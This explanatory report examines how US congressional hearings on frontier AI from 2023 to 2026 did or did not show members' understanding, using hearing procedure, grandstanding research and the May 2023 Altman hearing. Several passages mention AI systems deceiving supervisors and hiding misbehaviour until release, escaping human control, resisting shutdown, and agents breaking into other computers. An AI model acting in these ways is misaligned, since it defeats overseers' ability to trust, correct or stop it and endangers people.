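# What US congressional hearings on frontier AI revealed about members' understanding, 2023 to 2026

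## How congressional hearings work and which ones dealt with frontier AI

Between May 2023 and December 2026, US congressional committees publicly questioned company executives, researchers, former employees and officials about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. The best known of these models run chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Members' understanding matters because Congress can write national rules for the companies that build the models, and hearings are one of the few places where outsiders can watch members work through the subject. When a witness raises a point, a member may show that they understand it by stating it correctly or using it, or they may misread or ignore it. To tell these responses apart, readers need to know something about how hearings run and what the models could do at the time of the hearing.

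### Who calls a hearing and who testifies

Congress has two chambers, the Senate and the House of Representatives, and each does most of its detailed work in committees and smaller subcommittees. In each chamber, the majority party chairs every committee, and the minority party's leader on a committee is called the ranking member.

The chair decides whether a hearing takes place. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a set of short guides by the nonpartisan research staff of Congress, committee staff start with a memorandum to the chair covering the reasons for the hearing, possible witnesses and "political considerations". Most Senate committees need only one senator present to hear testimony. The Service's *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026) distinguishes four kinds: legislative hearings collect information for possible bills, oversight hearings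 review the work of the executive branch, investigative hearings look into alleged wrongdoing, and confirmation hearings examine presidential nominees. The kinds overlap, and a committee does not have to write a bill after a hearing.

Committee staff find the witnesses and often interview them before the chair sends a formal invitation. If most of the minority members on a Senate committee ask, they can call their own witnesses on at least one day, though the Congressional Research Service notes that senators seldom invoke this rule because the two sides usually agree on a list. The House minority has a similar right, but the Congressional Research Service (2013) points out that the majority still sets the day and place. For example, *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), the House Oversight Committee's record of a September 2025 hearing, labels one of the three witnesses "Minority Witness".

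The choice of witnesses limits what members can learn at a hearing. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, called a hearing in May 2025 to examine how removing regulatory barriers could speed up AI. The committee's announcement, *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), divides the AI supply chain into infrastructure, hardware and software and presents the witnesses as representatives of those parts. No witness was there to warn that advanced AI might escape human control. A senator's silence about that danger is therefore weaker evidence of what the senator understood than it would be if a witness had just described it.

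### Rounds of questions and the work of staff

House rules guarantee each committee member five minutes to question each witness, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015). A committee may give selected members more time, up to an hour split equally between the parties. The Senate has no chamber-wide limit, but several committees set their own, and some of these allow each member five minutes per witness until everyone present has had a turn.

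A member usually gets one short turn to question the whole panel, and the witnesses' answers count against that time. At the first major hearing, in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal announced seven-minute rounds, so a senator who put one question to all three witnesses had little more than two minutes for each, including the answer. One round for the 13 senators who attended would take about an hour and a half. Some committees call on members by seniority, alternating between the parties, and others by order of arrival, so members called late may find that colleagues have already asked the obvious questions. When a member drops a subject after one answer, the transcript alone rarely shows whether the member missed its importance or ran out of time.

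Members also receive help preparing for hearings. Senate witnesses generally submit written testimony at least a day ahead, and staff may summarise it. Staff also compile a briefing book, which can include a chronology, the relevant bills, biographies of the witnesses and suggested questions. According to the Congressional Research Service, committee staff often draft questions or talking points for senators. For a January 2026 hearing with Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the House Science Committee (2026) circulated a charter with five "overarching questions", including one about which laws would complement the White House plan for AI. A precise technical question may therefore have come from an aide, a problem that researchers on congressional behaviour have studied. Members could also read a warning in the written testimony before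 the witness gave it aloud, which makes it harder to excuse a member who passed over it.

### Written questions, roundtables and private briefings

After a hearing, members can send witnesses further written questions, called questions for the record. These can show interest from members who are not on the attendance list. *Winning the AI Race* (2025), the Senate Commerce Committee's record of the May 2025 hearing, includes answers by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to written questions from nine senators. Three of them, Roger Wicker, Marsha Blackburn and Tammy Baldwin, are not listed as present. However, written questions are weaker evidence of a member's own understanding, because staff have time to draft them and nobody outside the office can tell who read the replies.

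A roundtable drops the fixed turns and lets participants talk to one another. The Senate's best-known AI roundtables were a series of closed "AI Insight Forums" under the majority leader, Chuck Schumer. Gabby Miller's *Transcript* (2023) places the first in September 2023, the day after a public hearing on AI. The House had a task force under the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu. Its December 2024 report contained 66 findings and 89 recommendations, according to the *Opening Statement of Chairman Jay Obernolte*.

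Private briefings leave no public transcript. Blumenthal recalled in September 2024 that Altman had once visited the senator's office, described an earlier version of OpenAI's technology and promised safeguards. Members may therefore know a good deal that they never show in public, and some of what they say at a hearing continues a private conversation.

Senate committees must post a transcript or recording of an open hearing within 21 business days, but the printed volume can take far longer. The volume for the 12 September 2023 hearing is dated 2025. The fullest text of the September 2024 hearing is Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024), which the site Tech Policy Press published in lightly edited form. It contains errors such as "GPT-01" for OpenAI's model o1, so an odd technical term may be a transcription error rather than the speaker's mistake.

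### The ideas members had to follow

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, the model takes in a passage of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment. If it gave the fragment that actually came next a probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which is near zero when *p* is close to 1 and large when *p* is close to 0. The training program then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous body of text.

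The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the program rewards the model for whole answers or completed tasks. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told senators in 2024 that human supervisors reward a system when it appears to be doing the right thing. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the result. Samuel Hammond, chief economist of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, credited reinforcement learning with the rapid gains in those fields. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus told senators in 2023 that even the makers do not entirely understand how their systems work.

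All of this takes compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply. Training is largely a vast amount of simple arithmetic, and graphics processing units can do many of the calculations at once. With more compute, a company can train a larger model on more text, give it more practice and serve more users. Compute is also the ingredient that Congress can most easily regulate, because chips are physical goods that cross borders and use electricity, while a new training method can spread through a research paper.

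Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no settled definition. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told senators that people generally use the term for AI roughly as smart or capable as a human. Saunders quoted the more demanding definition in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A chatbot that talks like a clever person might seem to meet Toner's definition but fall far short of the charter's, because it cannot do most jobs on its own. Members who disagree about whether AGI is near may therefore just be using different definitions. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly everything. Hammond told House members that every leading US AI company had the explicit goal of building it.

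Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that its developers and users intend. This is difficult partly because a system rewarded for appearing to behave well can get as much reward by deceiving its supervisor as by behaving well. Saunders warned that future systems might hide misbehaviour until after release. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

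Witnesses disagreed about whether AGI could become uncontrollable. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the idea science fiction in September 2023, arguing that humans will always decide how much power to give AI models. Saunders told the same subcommittee a year later that no one knows how to ensure that AGI will be safe and controlled. Dally assumed that people can take back power they have given to AI, which is the point in dispute. Still, Dally is a distinguished computer scientist, so a senator who shared his doubts in 2023 was not necessarily ignorant.

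### The hearings and the models of their day

Democrats controlled the Senate in 2023 and 2024, when Dick Durbin chaired the Judiciary Committee and Blumenthal led its subcommittee on privacy and technology. Republicans held the House throughout and took over the Senate in January 2025, which gave them the committee chairs in both chambers. Hearing titles changed with party control, from "Rules for Artificial Intelligence" under Blumenthal to "Winning the AI Race" under Cruz. The chair's own interests also mattered, since Blumenthal wrote a proposal to license companies engaged in high-risk AI development with a Republican, Josh Hawley.

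Blumenthal's subcommittee held the most hearings on the subject. The Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation* counts the September 2024 session as its sixth on AI in that Congress. Four of the six concerned frontier AI broadly and are the first four rows of the table below. Most of the attendance figures come from official records: the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) for May 2023, its companion volume *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) for July 2023, and *Oversight of A.I.* (2025) for September 2023. The committee's web page for the 2024 hearing, *Oversight of AI* (2024), lists the witnesses but not attendance, so the figure for that hearing is the chair plus the six questioners in the Whistleblowers Blog's *Need for Whistleblower Protections in Artificial Intelligence Industry*. Attendance lists show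 which members came, but not how long they stayed.

| Date | Committee and title | Witnesses | Members present | What leading models could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee, *Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence* | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Christina Montgomery (IBM), Gary Marcus (New York University) | 13 | GPT-4 wrote essays and working code, but invented facts and sources |
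| 25 July 2023 | Same subcommittee, *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation* | Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Yoshua Bengio (Mila), Stuart Russell (Berkeley) | 5 | Claude 2 had just joined GPT-4; abilities much as in May |
| 12 September 2023 | Same subcommittee, *Oversight of A.I.: Legislating on Artificial Intelligence* | William Dally (Nvidia), Brad Smith (Microsoft), Woodrow Hartzog (Boston University) | 7 | Still the GPT-4 generation |
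| 17 September 2024 | Same subcommittee, *Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives* | Helen Toner and William Saunders (both formerly OpenAI), Margaret Mitchell (formerly Google), David Evan Harris (formerly Meta) | At least 7 | OpenAI's o1, only days old, reached gold-medal level on problems from an international programming contest |
| 8 May 2025 | Senate Commerce, *Winning the AI Race: Strengthening U.S. Capabilities in Computing and Innovation* | Sam Altman, Lisa Su (AMD), Michael Intrator (CoreWeave), Brad Smith | 22 | Models reasoned through hard problems step by step; ChatGPT had over 500 million weekly users |
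| 17 September 2025 | House Oversight subcommittee, *Shaping Tomorrow: The Future of Artificial Intelligence* | Kinsey Fabrizio (Consumer Technology Association), Samuel Hammond, Nicol Turner Lee (Brookings Institution) | 6 | GPT-5 could do software tasks that take engineers about 2 hours 17 minutes |

Other hearings covered narrower subjects related to frontier AI. House members discussed the Chinese company DeepSeek in April 2025 and competition with China in June, and on 16 September 2025 senators heard from parents about chatbots and teenagers. Between December 2025 and June 2026, committees covered cyberattacks, jobs and the White House plan for AI. On 30 September 2026, after some AI agents had broken into other computer systems, senators questioned witnesses about agents, which use tools such as a browser to carry out many steps on their own.

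The last column of the table matters because expectations changed so quickly. In May 2023 Marcus suggested that AGI might be 50 years away. By September 2024 Toner reported that many people inside the leading companies expected it in 10 or 20 years, and some in as little as one to three. A year later, Hammond gave the House subcommittee a testable forecast based on measurements by METR, a research organisation. METR measures the length of software tasks by how long they take skilled people, then finds the length at which a model succeeds about half the time. That length had been doubling every four to seven months. Two more doublings from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes give just over nine hours, so Hammond expected agents to manage a full working day's task within about 8 to 14 months.

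The forecast held up. As of December 2026, the leading models, working alone or in large teams of agents, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research used to build their successors. Methods for aligning and monitoring these systems are still imperfect.

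## What a member's question can and cannot show about what the member believes

A member of Congress may ask a witness whether AI could escape human control without understanding the danger or worrying about it. The member may not have chosen the question, understood its terms or wanted to hear the answer. The hearing that Richard Blumenthal's Senate subcommittee held on 25 July 2023 has examples of most of these problems.

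### Why a single question is weak evidence

The words of a question may not be the member's own. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the July hearing, Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, thanked Blumenthal's staff for their work on the series of hearings. Blumenthal recalled that the May hearing had opened with a computer imitation of his own voice, reading an introduction that ChatGPT had written. Few members go that far, but a precise technical question may reflect only an aide's knowledge.

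A member who asks a simple question may already know the answer. Hawley asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, how large a stake Google had in the company. When Amodei could not remember exactly, Hawley cited press reports of a $300 million investment and a stake of at least 10 percent. Lawyers question witnesses this way to get a fact on the record under oath.

Members also ask questions for an audience outside the hearing room. By the next day, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had both publicised their questioning. *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, a press release from Blumenthal's office, began with election security. *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from Hawley's office, highlighted Big Tech's role in smaller AI companies, supply chain security and the offshoring of jobs. A wish for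 publicity makes it hard to tell whether a member raised a topic out of worry or because voters would like it, though the question may still be sincere, since members can campaign on things they believe.

Short turns cut off promising exchanges. Amodei had just begun to describe research that looks inside AI systems to see why they make the decisions they do when the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had to hand over to waiting colleagues. Her opinion of the research does not appear in that exchange, and a reader could easily mistake its absence for a lack of interest. Members may also stay silent on purpose, either to avoid giving a hostile witness another chance to speak or to leave a subject to a colleague who knows it better.

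Attendance is just as hard to interpret. Five of the subcommittee's 11 members came on 25 July, a day when many senators were flying back to Washington. Blumenthal had landed less than an hour before the hearing. The other six may have been uninterested in AI or delayed by travel. Members who attend have usually chosen to, and they probably know and care more about AI than the average member, so anyone who judges Congress by them is likely to overestimate its knowledge and interest.

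A question is good evidence of understanding only if an informed member is much more likely to ask it than an uninformed one. Suppose, with invented figures, that members who understand alignment ask a sound prepared question about it at 60 percent of hearings, and that members who do not understand it but have capable aides do so at 40 percent. The question is then 1.5 times as likely to come from a member who understands alignment, so an observer who started with even odds should raise the estimate only to 60 percent after hearing it. If the member asks no such question, the estimate should fall only to 40 percent, so the observer cannot be very confident in either case.

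### What political scientists have measured

Political scientists have studied members' motives across thousands of hearings. Almost all of their data end before the first hearing on frontier AI, so the results describe how members usually behave.

The most detailed work is on grandstanding, which means using a hearing to send a political message. For *When Do Politicians Grandstand?* (2021), Ju Yeon Park analysed about 1.03 million statements by members at 12,820 House hearings between 1997 and 2016. Park defines grandstanding as praising or denouncing a person or institution, taking a position on a policy, or asking a question meant to embarrass or attack a witness. At the other end of Park's scale, members describe a situation objectively or ask for facts or expert opinion.

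Park recruited 169 online workers who had passed a test and showed them pairs of paragraphs from a set of 3,000. The workers chose the paragraph in each pair that sounded more like grandstanding. If paragraphs *i* and *j* have scores *a*ᵢ and *a*ⱼ, the statistical model gives the probability that a worker picks *j* as 1 / (1 + e^(−*b*(*a*ⱼ − *a*ᵢ))), where *b* measures how reliable the worker is. The probability is one half when the scores are equal and rises as *j*'s score increases relative to *i*'s. Park used this model to estimate each paragraph's score from 30,000 such choices, then trained software to predict the scores from the words and used it to score every statement from 0 to 100. On 300 paragraphs that the software had not seen, its predictions correlated with the workers' scores at 0.70, which is respectable but leaves plenty of room for error on any one statement.

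Park compared the same members' grandstanding scores in the majority and in the minority. Members scored higher in the minority, by about 0.6 points under divided government and about 1.3 points under unified government, when one party holds the presidency and both chambers. For comparison, one standard deviation in a member's average score from one Congress to another was 4.3 points. Committee chairs grandstanded less than other members, and grandstanding was more common in hearings with more speakers.

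Since January 2025 Republicans have held the presidency and both chambers, the situation in which Park found the biggest minority effect. A Democrat who sounded measured in 2023 and harsh in 2025 may therefore have lost power without changing their opinions. However, Park studied only the House, and most of the main AI hearings took place in the Senate. The definition would also count a sincere, well-informed warning about superintelligence as grandstanding, because it takes a position on policy, so a high score is weak evidence of whether the speaker is ignorant.

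How members ask questions also depends on the subject of the hearing. Lewallen, Park and Theriault (2024), in *Grandstanding in congressional hearings is not just about winning elections*, found more grandstanding at hearings about problems than at hearings about solutions or how to carry them out. A member could ask harsh questions at a hearing on chatbots that harmed teenagers and mild ones at a hearing on licensing rules while holding the same beliefs at both.

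Members do seem to gain votes by grandstanding. In a later study of House members, *Electoral rewards for political grandstanding*, Park (2023) linked each extra point of grandstanding to 0.07 percentage points more of the vote at the next election. Most members' scores changed by 4.3 points or less between Congresses, and a rise of 4.3 points would correspond to about 0.3 percentage points of the vote. Political action committees, which collect and donate campaign money, did not reward grandstanding and gave more to members who were good at moving bills. Park calls the findings correlational, because something else that changed over time might explain both the speeches and the votes. In *Supporting Information for Electoral Rewards for Political Grandstanding*, Park points to newspapers and other channels as ways voters hear about remarks at hearings that few of them watch. The press releases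 of July 2023 are an example of such a channel.

Party affects the wording of questions only slightly. Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar (2025), in *C-QUERI*, built a dataset of questions and answers from 16,130 House and Senate hearings from 2003 to early 2022. They removed speakers' names and trained a language model to predict the questioner's party from the question alone. It was right 59 percent of the time, compared with just under 52 percent for always guessing the more common party. With the names left in, accuracy rose to 92 percent, presumably because the model associated names with parties. The model did no better than a constant guess at distinguishing majority members from minority members.

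The results varied by committee, and three of the committees that later held AI hearings are among the ten largest in the data. The model scored 62.5 percent for the two Judiciary committees together, compared with 55.2 percent for always guessing the same party. The corresponding figures were 72.5 and 70.2 percent for House Oversight, and 61.0 and 60.5 percent for Senate Commerce. At Commerce, the wording of questions therefore differed very little by party. Rudra and colleagues suggest that in some committees both parties question witnesses in the same adversarial or technical way, and differ mainly in whom they target.

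This is compatible with Park's finding that moving into the minority changes how members speak. On Park's scale, the standard deviation among single statements is about 15 points, so a one-point shift is invisible in any one statement and appears only in averages over a great many. Likewise, one question from a member at an AI hearing is too noisy to support a conclusion about what the member believes, but dozens of statements over several years may be enough.

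Members' questions also depend on what witnesses tell them. Ban, Park and You (2023), in *How Are Politicians Informed?*, compiled records of 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 hearings from 1960 to 2018. For a subset of House hearings, they counted words associated with analysis, such as "data" and "estimate". Testimony from federal agency officials and from think tank and university witnesses had the highest share of these words, and testimony from private citizens had among the lowest. Officials used about 32 more of these words than citizens in an average testimony of 1,923 words. The measure is crude, since a witness can use the word "data" without presenting any. Still, the six main hearings on frontier AI between May 2023 and September 2025 had no witness from a federal agency, so members heard mostly from companies and researchers, several of whom had strong views on regulation.

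In 1995 Congress abolished its own Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on new technologies. Ban and colleagues found that the committees that had relied most on such internal advice then invited far fewer technical and scientific witnesses. Some of what looks like a member's personal ignorance may therefore reflect the loss of technical advice within Congress.

Members of both parties also grandstand more when they question researchers, especially if the researchers come from think tanks or the issue is polarised, according to *Scientists in Congress* by Ban, Park and You. A senator who lectures a computer scientist about AI may be following this general habit, so it helps to compare the senator's questions with those that colleagues put to the same witness.

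### Leach's study of the Senate hearings

Most of this research covers hearings on every subject, but Rachel Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) closely examines the six "Oversight of A.I." hearings that Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Four were on frontier AI, one on journalism and one on election deepfakes, with about 15 hours of testimony in total. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then grouped passages of one to six lines by theme to find which understandings of AI the participants shared. Leach's aim was to trace how companies influence what legislators think.

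Leach identifies three shared understandings. The first is that AI will bring tremendous benefits. Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke of one day helping to cure cancer and address climate change, but added that current systems could not do so. Leach argues that senators then dropped such qualifications and spoke as if the benefits were proven. The second is that AI is inevitable. William Dally of Nvidia said that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and the Democrat Cory Booker used the same image. The third, which Leach calls AI nationalism, is that US companies are doing necessary work that promotes American values, and that heavy regulation would help China. In Leach's view, all three make it harder for senators to consider limits on the companies and draw attention away from present harms such as scams, discrimination and energy use.

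The evidence for the claim about lost qualifications is thin. Leach offers two main examples. In the first, Dick Durbin spoke of AI's "positive potential" and said that drug companies "could" use it to find new treatments, which keeps the uncertainty. In the second, Blumenthal said at the July 2023 hearing that "there are enormously productive uses" and mentioned curing cancer. That does sound like a statement about the present, but Blumenthal had described the "potential for benefits in curing diseases" in the opening statement at the same hearing. One loosely worded sentence later that afternoon does not show that the senator had forgotten the difference between potential and present uses.

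A better example from the same hearing concerns danger. Blumenthal told the witnesses that they all seemed to agree that superhuman AI was perhaps just a couple of years away. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, answered that it could take a few years but also a couple of decades. Blumenthal had turned an uncertain forecast into a firm one. This supports Leach's general point, but the error exaggerated how soon a danger might arrive, which is hard to explain as repeating the industry's promises.

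The order of events also weakens the argument that senators took their ideas from industry. Booker spoke of the genie in May 2023, four months before Dally did. Leach quotes Chris Coons as taking up AI nationalism from industry witnesses, but Coons also spoke in May, before Dally and another executive Leach quotes on the subject had testified. Senators may have absorbed these ideas from companies outside the hearings, or the ideas may already have been common in Washington, and the transcripts cannot show which.

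Some quotations look different in context. Blumenthal called for licensing, independent testing and a new agency to enforce the rules at the same hearing where he predicted that a pause in AI development would not happen. Yet Leach concludes from that prediction that the senator was unwilling to consider slowing AI or limiting the companies. Leach also quotes Klobuchar's phrase about an "American way of putting things in place" as a sign of AI nationalism, but she was calling for guardrails, and for the United States to write its own instead of leaving the task to other countries.

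The method also has weaknesses. Leach coded the passages alone, so nobody checked whether a second reader would sort them the same way. Leach does not report how many passages fit or contradicted each theme, and a search for shared understandings will tend to miss disagreement. Leach's account of the method and the appendix both give the number of witnesses as 21, but Leach writes in the results that industry supplied "ten of sixteen participants". With the correct total of 21, industry's share falls from 63 percent to 48 percent. The ten also seem to include Bengio and Gary Marcus, whom the appendix labels as both academic and industry, although Marcus appeared as a critic and Bengio urged governments to stop companies from releasing more large models.

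The largest problem is Leach's premise that AI models copy patterns from their training material and "only predict", and that the prospect of much more capable systems is hype. This leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for writing a program that works, whether or not its training text contained anything similar. Leading models were also finishing day-long software tasks by late 2026, which counts against the premise. In September 2026, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the company's new model, Astra, might qualify as AGI. Brockman has a commercial interest in saying so, but a senator who took that possibility seriously in 2023 was not simply repeating a sales pitch.

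Parts of Leach's case do not depend on that premise. AI can be powerful and still waste energy, discriminate or enrich a few companies. Senators can also be too quick to accept a company's account of its own product, even when the product is good.

### Two ideas of a well-informed senator

Leach judges senators by whether they doubt companies' promises, give present harms priority and treat the development of AI as a choice that Congress could limit. Other observers use almost the opposite standard, judging members by whether they take AGI seriously and see that it might be dangerous.

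*What Washington Says About AGI*, an online post, is the most systematic attempt to apply this second yardstick. Its author used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search the web for every current member's public statements on AI, then used GPT-4o to score how seriously each member took AGI (how "AGI-pilled" they were), how concerned they were about human extinction, and how much they focused on China. Roughly 20 members qualified as AGI-pilled, and the search found no substantial quotes for 151. The author spot-checked some scores and found them reasonable, but warned that the method is subjective and noisy.

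Some of the quotes that illustrate the list do not mention AGI or anything close to it. One representative is listed for saying AI is probably "one of the most consequential technology transformations of the century", which someone could also say about an ordinary business tool. The 151 members without quotes also call for caution, because they may know nothing about AI or may sit on committees that never discuss it.

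*Washington is waking up to AGI*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, also judged members' understanding by their questions, in this case at a June 2025 House hearing about China. It praised questions from members "who seem to actually understand the technology". That inference is unsafe because staff may have drafted the questions. Several members of both parties raised different points about advanced AI at the hearing, which is stronger evidence than a single question, but a common briefing could produce the same effect.

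The two standards can lead to opposite judgments of the same hearing. Leach found the July 2023 hearing full of industry assumptions. *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023), from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, commended the witnesses and members for their "substantive discussion of existential risks from AI". *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk* expressed surprise at how much of the hearing dealt with such risks. Blumenthal was counted among the AGI-pilled partly for saying that the future "is not science fiction or fantasy". By Leach's standard, such talk lends credibility to the companies' boldest claims.

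Observers can judge the same question differently. Suppose a senator says to the head of an AI company: "You expect your systems to do most of your researchers' work within two years. How do we make sure that America gets there before China, and that people can still switch the system off?" Leach would probably object that the senator accepts a company's forecast without asking for evidence, treats the outcome as inevitable and turns it into a national race. The question also leaves out workers, electricity and anyone the company's products already harm. An observer using the AGI yardstick would be impressed that the senator mentioned automated AI research and loss of control together. On the post's 0-to-100 scale for China, the question might score about 50, the mark for members who cite China but also have other concerns.

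Both observers would be grading the senator's priorities, and their grades wouldn't show whether the senator understands the subject, because an aide could have written every word. A fairer, narrower test is whether the member stated the facts and the witness's position correctly, given what people knew at the time. The made-up question passes that test if the company did make the forecast, but the senator's understanding remains unknown until the witness replies.

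### Which kinds of evidence are stronger

The witness's reply gives the member something to react to. Suppose the executive answers that employees will review every change the system makes to its successor. If the senator then asks how they will spot a harmful change when the system knows more than they do, the senator has understood the central difficulty in alignment. If the senator changes the subject, an observer learns very little. An aide can anticipate some answers, but few uninformed members could come up with the right follow-up on the spot. If informed members do so 30 percent of the time and uninformed members 3 percent (these figures are also invented), the likelihood ratio is 10, and an observer who started at even odds should now be about 91 percent confident that the member is informed.

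Real follow-ups are often less technical. In July 2023, Hawley asked whether Google planned to build Anthropic's chatbot into its search engine. Amodei said that this was "not occurring at the present time". Hawley noticed the evasion and asked again about plans. The computer scientist Stuart Russell compared labels on AI-made political videos to the clear print on credit card offers. Klobuchar objected that a credit card is nothing like a fake report of a nuclear explosion, and Russell then suggested a big red frame around the whole image. Both senators were plainly listening and thinking, although neither exchange required much knowledge of how AI works.

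Statements repeated over years are the best evidence of what a member believes, as distinct from what the member understands. They are most convincing when the member keeps making them to different audiences or after moving between the majority and the minority. Later statements can also correct a hasty judgment. In May 2023, Blumenthal suggested that Altman's warning about humanity's survival might have been about jobs, but in July he spoke of extinction and of an AI system that resists any attempt to turn it off. If the same aide writes the same line for five hearings, however, the repetitions count as only one piece of evidence.

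Remarks at quieter events can help separate belief from performance. Rep. Min's office posted an account of a gathering where one lawmaker asked a panel whether, in the AI race, "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". The lawmaker had fewer voters to impress there than at a televised hearing, but the congressman's office still published the account.

A bill shows a member's priorities more clearly than a question does, because it commits the member to a particular remedy that opponents can attack. When Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligence permanently, as Axios reported, it was reasonable to infer that he thought superintelligence was possible. That month Semafor described growing support for a separate bipartisan Senate bill on AI safety, while Representative Ro Khanna called for certification of new models and criminal penalties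 for companies. These proposals show that members disagree about what to do, but they are weaker evidence of technical understanding, since staff work on bills too. Slides by Kiri Wagstaff (2026) on AI work for Senator Mark Kelly describe drawing up ideas for legislation, then getting the senator's feedback and priorities. In that process, the senator decides what matters but may never need to explain how a model works.

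Written questions submitted after a hearing are weaker evidence of what a member believes, because the member may only have approved them. However, a series that builds on earlier answers shows sustained interest. A single prepared question asked at the hearing is about as weak, unless the member goes on to use the answer.

A member's silence about a danger is usually the weakest evidence of what the member believes. It is stronger evidence when a witness has described the danger both in written testimony and aloud, and the member has time left but spends it on something else. If the member does this at several hearings and never mentions the danger in a speech, an interview or a bill, the most likely explanation is ignorance or indifference, though the record may still not show which.

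## May 2023: senators question Sam Altman

Blumenthal's subcommittee began its series of AI hearings on 16 May 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, the psychologist and AI critic. All 13 senators who attended asked questions. The mood was friendly, and Dick Durbin called the occasion historic because he could not remember large companies coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". About 60 lawmakers had dined with Altman the night before and asked him questions for more than two hours, according to Axios (2023). The hearing was the first of the six that Leach later studied.

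### The question about Altman's worst fear

Blumenthal said in his opening statement that "perhaps the biggest nightmare" was a new industrial revolution that would put millions of people out of work. During his questions, he returned to jobs and read out a sentence in which Altman called the development of superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal told him, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs", and asked what Altman's biggest nightmare was and whether he shared the concern about jobs.

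The sentence comes from Altman's 2015 blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*, which never mentions jobs. Altman argued that a machine far more capable than people could kill them without hating them. Most goals it might have could make use of resources that people need, so it might wipe people out while pursuing its goal, much as people wash bacteria off their hands. He added that programs often reach their objectives in ways nobody predicted, and that software able to improve itself could get out of control very quickly. He thought an engineered virus was a more certain threat, but unlikely to kill everybody.

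The post is therefore about loss of control ending in human extinction. Mass unemployment is a different danger, because AI that did exactly what its owners wanted could cause it, and people would still be alive to respond with taxes, training or new laws.

Altman did not correct the senator. He said that GPT-4 would automate some jobs completely and help to create better ones, and that it was "a tool, not a creature", good at tasks and not at whole jobs. Montgomery also talked about jobs. Marcus, who answered last, said that AGI would eventually replace a large share of human work. He added that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear and that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is". When Blumenthal invited him to respond, Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He said this could happen in many ways but named none.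 Blumenthal thanked him and moved on to Josh Hawley.

Blumenthal thus misidentified the danger in the quotation and, after Marcus pointed out the mistake, did not ask what kind of harm Altman meant. Altman is partly to blame, because he knew what he had written and had two chances to explain it. The Decoder reported that he "didn't really want to answer like he had before", and the senators seemed to accept his optimistic view of jobs, according to a commentary in The Japan Times (2023). Reading his prepared statement beforehand would not have helped them much, because Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, devoted a section to AI's economic effects and did not mention extinction.

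A more charitable reading is that Blumenthal understood the quotation and was steering towards a subject on which he could legislate. His wording was tentative, and he had raised jobs before any witness spoke. But jobs were an odd choice for that purpose. Retraining programmes fall mostly to other committees, and the remedies in his opening statement, such as testing, disclosure and liability, would do little to stop a company replacing its staff, whereas safety testing suits dangerous systems much better. And if he wanted to keep extinction out of the discussion, he had no reason to read out a sentence about it and then ask an open question about nightmares.

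Other remarks suggest that Blumenthal was confused about the quotation but aware of the wider issue. Near the end he asked Marcus how soon self-aware AI might be practical. He also told Altman, after mentioning their private talks, that the danger from more capable systems "may be closer than a lot of people appreciate". Perhaps an aide had given him the sentence without the rest of the post. He did not repeat the mistake. He spoke of extinction in July, and in September 2024, according to the Tech Policy Press transcript, he recalled Altman's worst fear as significant harm to the world.

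### How the questions divided

The Senate Judiciary Committee's record contains roughly 60 questions, counting follow-ups on the same point as part of the original question and a question to several witnesses as one. The table sorts them by what the senator asked for. Another reader might classify several of them differently, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Subject | Questions | Share |
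|---|---|---|
| Rules, licences, agencies and international bodies | 23 | 38% |
| Market concentration and business models | 7 | 12% |
| Copyright and payment for creators | 5 | 8% |
| Privacy | 5 | 8% |
| Liability | 4 | 7% |
| Elections and persuasion | 4 | 7% |
| Testing and transparency | 2 | 3% |
| Safeguards within models | 2 | 3% |
| Altman's worst fear; self-aware or self-improving AI | 2 | 3% |
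| One each on jobs, drones, children, a pause, languages and other uses of AI | 6 | 10% |

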